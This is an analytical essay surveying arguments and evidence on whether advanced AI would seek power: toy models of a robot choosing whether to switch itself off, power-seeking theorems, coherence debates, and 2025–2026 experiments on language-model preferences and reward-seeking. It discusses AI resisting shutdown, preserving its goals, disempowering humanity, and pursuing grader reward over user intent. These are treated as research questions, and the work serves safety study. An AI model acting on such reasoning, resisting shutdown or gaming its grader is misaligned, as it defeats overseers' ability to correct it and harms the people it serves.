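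Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many projects, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he values the money less than the time it would take to get. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that even an agent that pursues power may stop well short of disaster. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if it succeeded.

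### A robot with one switch and three rooms

A small example shows how much the case for power-seeking depends on what is assigned utility. A robot in a hall can cut the power to its motors or leave it on. It then commands its motors to take it to the kitchen, the study or the garage. It reaches the room it chose if the power is on, and otherwise stays in the hall whichever command it sends.

Suppose we know nothing about the robot's goals, so we draw a utility for each of the four final states independently from one continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to be the best. The robot can reach three of them only by leaving the power on, so it leaves the power on with probability 3/4.

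Now suppose we draw utilities for histories instead. With the power off, sending the kitchen command and sending the study command become different outcomes, although the robot sits in the hall either way. Each branch now has three outcomes, so the probability of staying on drops to 1/2. The robot is still a perfect maximizer in the same building, but its utility function can now reward it for sending commands that do nothing.

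The gap widens if the robot sends five commands in a row, each taking it to one of the three rooms if the power is on.

| We draw utilities for | Outcomes behind "off" | Outcomes behind "on" | Chance of staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final states | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Sequences of locations | 1 | 243 | 99.6% |
| Histories (locations and commands) | 243 | 243 | 50% |

The robot is more likely to stay on if its utility depends on all the states it visits than if it depends only on the final one. This bias disappears if its utility can also depend on the commands it issues. However, the even split in the last row assumes that the robot keeps issuing commands after it is switched off, even though its motors no longer respond. If switching off also stopped the commands, "off" would lead to a single history and the robot would almost certainly stay on. The even split is more realistic for a robot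 locked in a cupboard, which can keep pressing buttons to no effect.

### From three rooms to a theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) proves general results of this kind. It uses a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a reward for each state, and actions that lead from each state to others with fixed probabilities. An optimal policy maximizes expected total reward, where a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, and a higher γ means the agent cares more about the future.

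The theorems don't require any particular distribution of rewards. They start with an arbitrary assignment of rewards to states and include every way of rearranging those rewards. Suppose the robot's four final states have utilities of 10, 6, 3 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign these utilities to the states. The hall gets the 10 in six of them and a room gets it in the other 18, so staying on is best in 18 of the 24. Any four different numbers would give the same count.

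In general, suppose the possibilities available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabeled, and the agent can't reach either set in any other way. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled reward functions as the second. This is the sense in which optimal policies "tend to" keep options open.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

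POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)],

where V\* is the most discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E averages over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two others and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three such states to choose from, the power is 3/4.

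The theorems imply that agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future tend to avoid any single state they could never leave. Models of AI often represent shutdown as such a state. In Pac-Man, a player about to run into a ghost can end the game or turn away and reach thousands of other positions to settle in. Most reward functions favor turning away, although most are unrelated to the game's real score.

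These results assume that rewards attach to states rather than actions, and that every way of shuffling the rewards is equally relevant to the count. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, and they only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Turner later connected the counting to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If preferences satisfy the axioms, relabeling their outcomes relabels the matching utility function in the same way. So if 18 of 24 shuffled utility functions favor staying on, the 18 matching sets of preferences do too. Coherence over final states is therefore some evidence that the robot will stay on. But if every action leaves equally many histories open, as in the table, coherence over full histories is no evidence of this. The result makes Shah's objection more precise by identifying a premise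 that would answer it, namely that the preferences are over final states. In 2023, Turner judged one of these follow-ups technically correct but irrelevant to alignment in practice, because real policies aren't optimal and the rewards used in training aren't a system's goals.

### Time, space and simplicity

An agent with a utility function over future states may still have little reason to seek power if it looks only a short way ahead. With a discount rate of 0, the robot compares the hall with the power off and the hall with the power on, and ignores the rooms it could visit afterward, so it is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow's example is an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would delay the delivery.

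It also matters how much of space the utility function covers. In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, the universe is divided into regions, and an agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. The agent will take the resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever it can put them to better use elsewhere. If it cares somewhat, so that nothing in the region can change its total utility by more than *c*, it will still take them if it gains more than *c* from using them elsewhere.

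Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds this unsurprising and compares it to the way he grinds coffee beans every morning without caring much about their welfare. If designers made the agent care most about the region where people live, then by the same reasoning it would move resources into that region. The model shows why a wide-scope goal is risky when its weights are wrong, since even remote places are useful to the agent, but it gives no reason to expect the weights to be wrong.

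Assuming that the utility function is simple could support a prediction of power-seeking only alongside a claim about which concepts are simple for the system. Shah's twitching robot is simple and has no goals, and even among functions over final states, one that rewards being switched off is as simple as one that rewards being in the kitchen. If we gave simpler functions more weight, the robot's three rooms might no longer count for three times as much as the hall.

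### What would an agent with random desires do?

Gallow asks how far instrumental convergence goes, assuming an AI's desires are random. He imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia and represents her desires by a number for each way the world could turn out. The numbers are drawn independently, each from a distribution symmetric about the same mean. Sia maximizes expected utility.

In any one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. This is consistent with the robot's 3/4 chance of staying on, because three of its four plans involve staying on. The robot has an even chance of preferring switching off to any one of those plans, but it switches off only if it prefers that to all three, which has a probability of 1/4.

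Gallow finds the same effect in a game where, each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize the next day. If there are ten prizes and other things are equal, only one plan in ten takes the first prize, so she will probably wait. She is therefore biased toward choices that lead to more choices. With normally distributed desires, she is also biased toward acts that leave less to chance.

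In many decisions, the agent is also biased toward keeping her desires. Suppose she will end up with prize A if she changes them, but can choose between A and B if she doesn't. She keeps her desires in two of the three possible worlds. If the utilities of these worlds are independent draws from one distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or better technology. A bias toward further choices can work against survival. Suppose an agent, Sia, can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. If the game has at most ten rounds, she has 11 possible plans, and only one of them takes the safe option immediately. If she is equally likely to adopt each plan, she will probably pull the trigger.

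The argument depends most on the assumption that each world's utility is drawn independently. Real agents tend to value similar worlds similarly. If the robot doesn't care which room it is in, its three rooms have the same utility and count as one outcome, so its chance of staying on falls to 1/2. But similarity can also strengthen the case for convergence. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible ranks a vast number of worlds by a single quantity, and resources will usually help it make more of them. Independent draws almost never produce such an agent. Gallow told critics that the place to object was his probability distribution over desires, and asked which one they would use instead, a fair question that the mathematics of choice can't answer.

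*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* also disputes the bias toward keeping one's desires. It argues that rational agents need not preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal isn't thereby failing to take the means to a goal it has. Sia judges a change in her desires before it happens, by the desires she currently has, so she counts what she would lose. The two arguments use different standards of rationality, and a forecast depends on which standard the machine's behavior would fit.

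### Agents that are hard to satisfy

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. In his model, an expected-utility maximizer moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events. Its utility function over final outcomes comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no function in advance and gives zero probability to complete indifference. Tarsney doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent. He defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about.

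If one branch of the tree offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first branch than the second. If the first branch also lets the agent improve on each of those lotteries in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will run some risk to get there. Survival fits this pattern if we also idealize outcomes so that they don't record whether the agent still exists. An agent that survives could then do nothing and leave the world as its destruction would have left it, so surviving loses it no options.

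Tarsney proves that when choices open some possibilities and close others, as most real choices do, no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what a random agent will do. In a version of his proof with four outcomes, one branch lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A second branch lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

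| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance at the one good outcome. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which branch gives agents more of the power they want.

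How hard an agent is to satisfy also affects what it will risk. Suppose an AI that tries to take over the world gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If it expects 0.95 from leaving people in charge, it should try only if its chance of success is above 95%. If it expects 0.05, any chance above 5% is enough. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximizers would find such power tempting unless they already expected to do very well without it or the attempt would require them to give up too much. Convergence may be a poor guide to agents in a world with many other agents, like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much control.

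### From keeping options open to disempowering people

None of these models includes people whom the agent might disempower. Thorstad therefore accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. He argues that they show, at most, that an AI that already wants to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, when the question was whether it would want to disempower anyone. An agent might equally keep its options open to help people or save the whales.

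This is a good objection to treating the theorems as a complete argument for catastrophe, but they are still relevant to safety. Switching a system off is the obvious remedy when its goals turn out to be flawed, so a tendency to resist shutdown would matter even if the flaw had nothing to do with power.

An agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, and each would go along with any other suggestion, so each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another, so whether an AI conflicts with people depends on what it wants as well as on the value of power in general. Gallow adds that a world without people might offer an AI fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on it.

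Even an AI that competes for power may not want it enough to destroy its rivals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such an AI to a state that seeks power but doesn't destroy every competitor, because it gives some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. How reassuring this is depends on the size of that weight. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent with some concern for a region still strips it of resources if the gain elsewhere is large enough.

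### Who shuffles the utilities?

Thorstad also uses the same counting to reach the opposite conclusion. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states an agent can move around in but never leave. Suppose that cutting the power lets the robot choose one of nine pictures to display. "Off" now leads to nine final states and "on" to three, so by the original reasoning the robot switches itself off with probability 3/4.

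If that prediction is right, developers can easily make AI accept something close to shutdown. If it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would regard the pictures as much the same, the number of states is a poor predictor of the agent's behavior, and the original prediction about shutdown loses its support.

A defender could answer that the differences between the rooms matter to many goals, while the differences between the pictures don't. The kitchen has food, for example. This seems reasonable, but it adds a premise about which differences the agent cares about, and the theorems were supposed to work without one.

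We also learn little about any particular agent by shuffling its utilities. A robot that gives the hall a utility of 10 will switch itself off, even though 18 rearrangements of its utilities would have kept it on. Thorstad notes that an agent maximizes its own values, not permutations of them. The rearrangements matter only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them, for example after slightly different training. Developers don't assign utilities by shuffling them, and Tarsney acknowledges giving no reason to think the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

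Thorstad offers some evidence that they won't be. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and said that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. The answer shows that the model could recognize a terrible plan when someone described it, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do if a less obviously terrible plan would help it with a real task.

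Gallow calls for careful empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. For trained systems, this means finding which utility function best describes their choices in situations that researchers didn't use to fit it. Researchers could vary the actions that lead to a result while keeping the result the same, to see whether a system's choices depend on anything besides the result. They could delay the payoff to see how far ahead the system looks. They could also offer more computing power to a system that already has all it needs for its task. If it regularly declined the offer and let itself be switched off when it had finished, it would be hard to describe as a maximizer with a boundless goal, but that description would fit much better if it kept taking risks to acquire more.

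## The view that training and selection produce goal-directed AI, and the evidence

Many people who expect advanced AI to have goals base this on how AI systems are trained and selected, rather than on a theorem. Developers want systems that get results, training strengthens whatever scores well, and customers stop paying for software that wastes their money. A machine whose only goal is to perform a particular sequence of movements is possible, but on this view nobody has a reason to make one. The claim is about how real systems turn out, so experiments can count for or against it.

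### Pressure on incoherent agents

In 2021, Grace argued that Shah had shown only what is logically possible, when the question about AI is what is likely. Pressure toward coherence could make some behaviors much rarer without ruling any out.

She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. Suppose an assistant program agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds nothing but morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week instead of $5 and can't attend the morning classes.

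Suppose the program chooses by weighing better memberships against money, but weighs them differently each time. It then has a reason, by its own standards, to change how it chooses, and the change will affect what it does next. This is so even though an observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, or that it likes agreeing to things.

Grace illustrates the difference between behavior and what causes it with two couples in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying a chat. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

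Pressure toward coherence can come from an agent correcting itself, its makers correcting it, or more coherent rivals outcompeting it. This pressure would not matter to Shah's argument if becoming coherent could just as easily turn an agent into a twitcher. Grace guesses that agents will usually end up close to where they started, with fewer conflicts. Suppose an agent will trade one red ball for anything from 10 to 15 blue balls. Each time it buys a red ball for 15 and sells it for 10, it loses five blue balls. It is more likely to settle on an exchange rate of 12 than to develop a desire for one particular sequence of purchases, or for something unrelated, such as a ride on a dolphin. With a fixed rate, it wastes fewer balls and so pursues balls more effectively.

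This is plausible for an agent that already wants balls, but less helpful for an agent whose odd tastes are consistent. In another of Grace's examples, an agent values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days. Nothing inside the agent pushes it to change. An owner who would never trade more than 13 blue balls for a red one has a reason to change the agent, but that reason comes from the owner's preferences and would remain however coherent the agent was.

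Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that people still make inconsistent choices in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Her summary for AI Impacts lists roughly what an agent would need to reform itself. It has to notice the inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss to bother with it, respond to that risk by becoming more coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. The response can go wrong, because an agent that approved of every trade in a losing series might conclude that losing the money was good.

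A language model that stops learning before its release can't alter its preferences afterward, so any pressure toward consistency has to act through its developers. Researchers could test Grace's guess on agents that can revise themselves by letting them find and correct their inconsistent choices. The results would count against her guess if the agents left alone inconsistencies that made them do much worse, or if they became consistent by adopting aims unrelated to their earlier ones.

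### Ngo's objection and a narrower disagreement

In a comment on Grace's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a stronger argument for coherence wouldn't address his main concern, which is that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer. If an agent's preferences are whatever an observer can infer from its behavior, every agent counts as one. Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent, but she suggests in a footnote that such a preference might be a tendency to act in favor of certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo points out that this also defines preferences by behavior.

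He compares expected utility to the health points of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, for example that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, countered that it would be a huge advance if someone proved that doctors deciding whom to treat first should act as though patients had health points, even if the proof left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that such a system might help doctors set priorities, much as utilities help economists. But he argued that doctors trying to build the artificial liver with the most health points would overlook cells and metabolic pathways. He thinks people make a similar mistake when they use utilities to reason about how to design AI.

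Ngo is right that the parked cars don't tell us what to look for in a neural network, but research could answer his objection. If researchers could identify a model's preferences from its internal activity and use them to predict its choices in new situations, the concept would be clear enough for Grace's purposes. For now, experimenters have to choose something measurable to stand in for a preference or a goal.

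Shah's reply to Grace left little disagreement between them. Grace distinguished "weakly" having goals, where outcomes sometimes influence an agent's decisions, from "strongly" having them, where the agent pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that pressure toward coherence could turn weak goals into strong ones, though neither knew how large this effect would be. He mainly doubted the earlier step, from intelligence to having any goals at all. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system wouldn't care about anything, and thought it questionable at best whether the language model GPT-3 did.

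Another commenter questioned whether goals can be described on a single scale from weak to strong. People pursue many goals that they can't all maximize together, and often settle for partial success at several. Obsession and addiction are intensely goal-directed, but they haven't come to dominate human life. This suggests that competition could favor having goals without favoring having only one.

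### Why people would build systems with goals

Shah thinks economic pressure is a reason to expect goal-directed AI, and he regards this as fully compatible with his criticism of coherence arguments. For example, a company that wants cheaper deliveries might prefer a system that finds the savings by itself to one that needs an instruction for every step. He later became more confident that AI would be goal-directed, because he decided that deep reinforcement learning was more likely to produce very capable AI than he had thought. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns reward. He still thought it was unclear whether this method leads to goals.

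A useful system might also plan without pursuing a goal. Shah's example is Google Maps, which finds a route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. A critic answered that Google Maps works only within a model of the world that people gave it, and that an AI able to defend people against other dangerous AI would have to build its own model. The critic also argued that if such an AI's plans were too complicated for anyone to understand, people who carried them out blindly would be little more than extensions of the AI, and that if people could understand the plans, they might as well let the AI carry them out.

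A system that only proposes plans lets people reject or change the plans they understand, which they often do, though the critic has a point about plans that nobody can check. Shah's economic prediction would look wrong if companies were free to use systems that act on plans but kept choosing systems that only propose them, even for long and complicated work.

Training may also produce behavior that looks goal-directed in systems that weren't meant to have broad goals. One commenter on Shah's post observed that chess programs had become superhuman without trying to free up memory by shutting down other programs, which Omohundro's argument might lead us to expect them to do. Another replied that training could produce this behavior. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may close a program other than the one that caused the shortage. A chess program that searched very widely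 early in a game might trigger this, then use the freed memory to search better for the rest of the game. If that won more games, training would strengthen the habit, even though the chess program would contain no information about other programs.

The hypothetical story shows how selecting for results can favor programs that gather resources without planning to. It also shows why such a habit may not be a goal. On a computer that handled memory differently, the program would keep searching widely and gain nothing, whereas a program trying to get more memory would look for another way.

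Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives three reasons someone might expect AI that cares ruthlessly about consequences, which he labels external competition, internal competition and training. He agrees that each pushes AI in that direction. A commenter on Shah's post suggested something like internal competition, arguing that if part of an AI is goal-directed, that part will tend to remove behavior that gets in its way. Shah answered that proving this would require an assumption about the rest of the AI. The assumption matters because the other parts might be able to resist, or might be what keeps the system useful.

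### What reinforcement learning can remove

Yudkowsky later argued that Shah's objection misses how the coherence argument works in practice. If training scores an AI on later outcomes, strategies that go in circles will score poorly. Evolution has similarly selected against such strategies in animals, which mostly behave as though they had ranked desires. An AI could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but he expects reinforcement learning to eliminate preferences like that.

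The agent that paid three pennies to swap an apple for a banana, then a carrot, then the same apple illustrates his point. Suppose it starts with 100 pennies, and training rewards it for the fruit and money it has at the end. It ends with an apple and 97 pennies if it makes all three trades, but keeps the apple and all 100 pennies if it refuses them. Training will therefore favor refusal, even if the agent might have enjoyed holding each fruit along the way.

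Another commenter accepted this as a good argument but said that it supplies a premise the theorems lack. In the commenter's version, the case for danger rests on two premises, that the AI cares about outcomes, for whatever reason, and that a highly competent AI that cares about outcomes will seek power and resist shutdown. Shah's point was that the case needs the first premise, and reinforcement learning is one way to support it. The commenter strongly expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But since no theorem guarantees this, developers may be able to build AI that also cares about other things, which the commenter considers important for making AI safe.

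This is the best way to reconcile the two sides. Yudkowsky's premise is about a training process, so the conclusion depends on the process. If the grader gave the agent two pennies' worth of reward for every swap, training would favor circular trades. Training also can't penalize a preference that never affects the score, so an agent might refuse circular trades in fruit, which it met thousands of times, and accept them in something it never encountered.

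A high score doesn't require a goal either. A robot can get out of many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall, without considering where the exit is. If this rule works in all its training mazes, we can't tell from its score whether the robot is following the rule or wants to get out. We could find out by testing it in a maze where the rule fails. Yudkowsky's account would be hard to defend if agents graded on outcomes kept wasting resources by going in circles after long training on similar tasks. If they did so only on unfamiliar tasks, it would show that training had removed the behavior on familiar tasks without producing a general desire for good outcomes.

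More varied training should make narrow rules less successful. One participant in the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* thought that training powerful systems on a wide range of outcome-based tasks for an extremely long time could well produce agency with a broad scope. The participant considered this more dangerous than training a model to predict text, but didn't think it would obviously lead to disaster. Another comment suggested that the danger would matter less if safer methods had already produced AI that could do safety research about as well as people.

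### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B".

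Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers worked with how often each model chose one outcome over another. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted the formula

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, for example, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's answers, the more its preferences resemble a noisy ranking.

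The formula fitted larger models better, and larger models also had fewer circular preferences. If a model chose between each pair of outcomes by a fair coin toss, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This result is informative because the method doesn't guarantee it. The spacing between the fitted utilities depends on how reliably a model chooses one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the spacing from choices between lotteries.

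These results mainly concern coherence, and they are evidence against the idea that models' answers have no consistent structure. They are weaker evidence about completeness. The researchers treat a more decisive model as having more complete preferences, but a model that chooses each option half the time could be indifferent or have a preferential gap. Slightly improving one option would distinguish these cases.

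Because answers can depend on which outcome comes first, the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the results. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time and would look indifferent. Yet someone trading with this model could list the new item first every time and charge it a penny for each swap until it ran out of money. Orderly average preferences wouldn't prevent this, because an agent in the world faces one wording at a time. If a model's ranking changed substantially when researchers paraphrased the outcomes, that would also count against reading the ranking as a stable set of values.

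Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with growing coherence. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. Larger models' answers fitted a hyperbolic discount curve increasingly well, and an exponential curve less well. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, which can make them change their minds as time passes. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1*n* if it arrives in *n* months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, which it values at about $923. A year in advance, it values the same two payments at about $455 and $480, so it prefers the larger one. It might pay a penny to arrange the later payment, then another penny a year later to switch back, like the agent with the two-cent switch.

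The researchers didn't test for this reversal, which would happen only if a model applied the same curve again at the later date. They take the result to mean that the models place considerable weight on the future. But if the reversal did occur, larger models' choices would be less consistent from one date to another, even though their preferences about outcomes are more consistent.

Some of the experiments also bear on goals. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In another test, larger models' ratings of intermediate situations more closely matched how likely those situations were to lead to a good result. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. Valuing something as a means is part of having a goal, but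 none of these questions required a model to do anything to get what it preferred. The evidence would be stronger if a model gave up something it valued, in a task with real consequences, to bring about an outcome it ranked highly.

The researchers also trained probes, simple programs that try to read a quantity from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted preferences almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This partly provides what Ngo asked for. But a probe can find information the model doesn't use. To show that these internal values cause the model's choices, researchers would have to change the values and see whether the choices changed accordingly.

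The results on what the models preferred were mixed. Larger models were generally more opposed to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, but they also rated changes to their own values less favorably. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. These findings fit Shah's point that danger depends on which outcomes an AI ranks highly, and that we can learn little about this from consistency alone.

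### Do capable models fail in consistent ways?

If advanced AI competently pursued the wrong goal, its failures should follow a pattern. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed instead that as things become more intelligent, their behavior tends to become less coherent and harder to describe with a single goal. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He had asked one group to rank various AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence. But the survey measured impressions, and people may notice more contradictions in things that do more.

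Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models, with Sohl-Dickstein among the authors. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

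The tests included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and programming tasks that require a model to fix a problem in existing software. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Nearly all the tests included at least 30 attempts at each question.

The clearest result was that more of the models' error came from variance on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain some of this, since harder questions take longer. But when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, the longer ones were substantially more inconsistent, though about as accurate.

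The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They seemed to learn the target sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably.

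The measure is a share of the error, so it needs careful interpretation. Suppose a program has to pass one test, and we score each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

| Pass rate | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The model that passes 90% of the time is by far the most reliable, but it has the highest error-incoherence, because its few failures are exceptions to what it usually does. With a single test of this kind, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so it is a poor guide to how erratic a model is overall. This dependence on the pass rate doesn't account for the result about length, since the longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate.

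A system can also fail inconsistently while pursuing a goal. A thief who tries random combinations on a safe fails in a different way each time but always wants the same thing. And a model can fail very consistently because of a harmless habit, such as always rounding down, rather than a goal. The study is therefore direct evidence about coherence, in the sense of getting the same result each time, but only indirect evidence about goal-directedness.

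The results of Hägele and colleagues are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models are more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to find out what a model prefers on average, which removes most of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. A model can have a stable average ranking and still act on it unreliably. Averaging also helped in Hägele and colleagues' tests. When they pooled o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in proportion to the size of the group. But they note that an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again.

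They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they chose tasks with clear right answers and believe the training objectives for them were not meaningfully wrong. People who fear misdirected goals have in mind cases where developers reward the wrong thing, and there the researchers worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. The models also date from 2025, and today's systems can work reliably on much longer tasks. If newer models, given long tasks with a flawed reward, made the same rewarded mistake in nearly every attempt, that would be strong evidence against the hot mess theory, while scattered mistakes would support it.

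### Does training teach models to seek reward?

Reinforcement learning might produce a model whose goal is reward itself. Such a reward-seeker does whatever it believes its grader will reward. This is hard to detect because graders usually reward what users want. Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader rewards a particular style of code, and the model starts to write that way. It might be seeking reward, or it might have inferred that the user wants that style.

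*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) presents a way to separate these motives. Researchers make a model believe that the grader rewards one behavior while users or developers want another, then observe which it does. They instill these beliefs by training the model further on invented documents that present them as fact. This has an advantage over describing the grader in a prompt, which might lead the model to recognize the test and behave differently.

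A test of this kind provides evidence about goal-directedness, because a reward-seeker's behavior should change with its beliefs about what earns reward. A model that merely had a fixed habit of writing code in one style would keep that style whatever it believed the grader preferred. The test provides less evidence about coherence, since a model could seek reward and still have circular preferences about everything else.

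Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking by applying the test to versions of a model from different stages of training. If later versions followed their users as often as early ones did, or did not act on what they had learned about the grader, that would be evidence against the idea.

Reinforcement learning might favor reward-seeking because reward-seeking works in many settings. *Physics of RL* gives a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at the start can become dominant by the end of training if the training is diverse enough.

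A simpler calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed at a task either through a habit that works only for that kind of task or by reasoning about what the grader wants. Each round of training doubles the weight of whatever works on that round's task, and the reasoning starts with a thousandth of the weight of each habit. If all 20 rounds use one kind of task, the habit and the reasoning both double 20 times, so the reasoning still has a thousandth of the habit's weight. With two kinds of task and ten rounds of each, each habit doubles ten times, while the reasoning doubles 20 times and ends up with about the same weight as each habit. With four kinds of task and five rounds of each, the reasoning ends up with about 33 times the weight of each habit.

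In this calculation, training strengthens both approaches in every round, but a real model has to try an approach before training can strengthen it, which favors whatever it already does often. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern rich-get-richer and uses it to illustrate how a model's character before reinforcement learning affects the result. If this effect is strong, two AI models could go through the same varied training and come out with different goals. Both toy models address which goals emerge, and neither tests whether an agent's preferences are consistent. An experiment could check both toy models by varying how many kinds of task are used while keeping the total amount of training fixed. If reward-seeking didn't increase with variety, the first toy model would be missing something important.

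People who use these systems every day disagree about whether the systems behave like reward-seekers. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argued that a model that always sought reward would be less trustworthy and much more annoying than the ones people use. In this view, it would waste enormous amounts of time and money on strategies that worked in training but obviously fail elsewhere. Another participant objected that this argument puts too much weight on personal experience.

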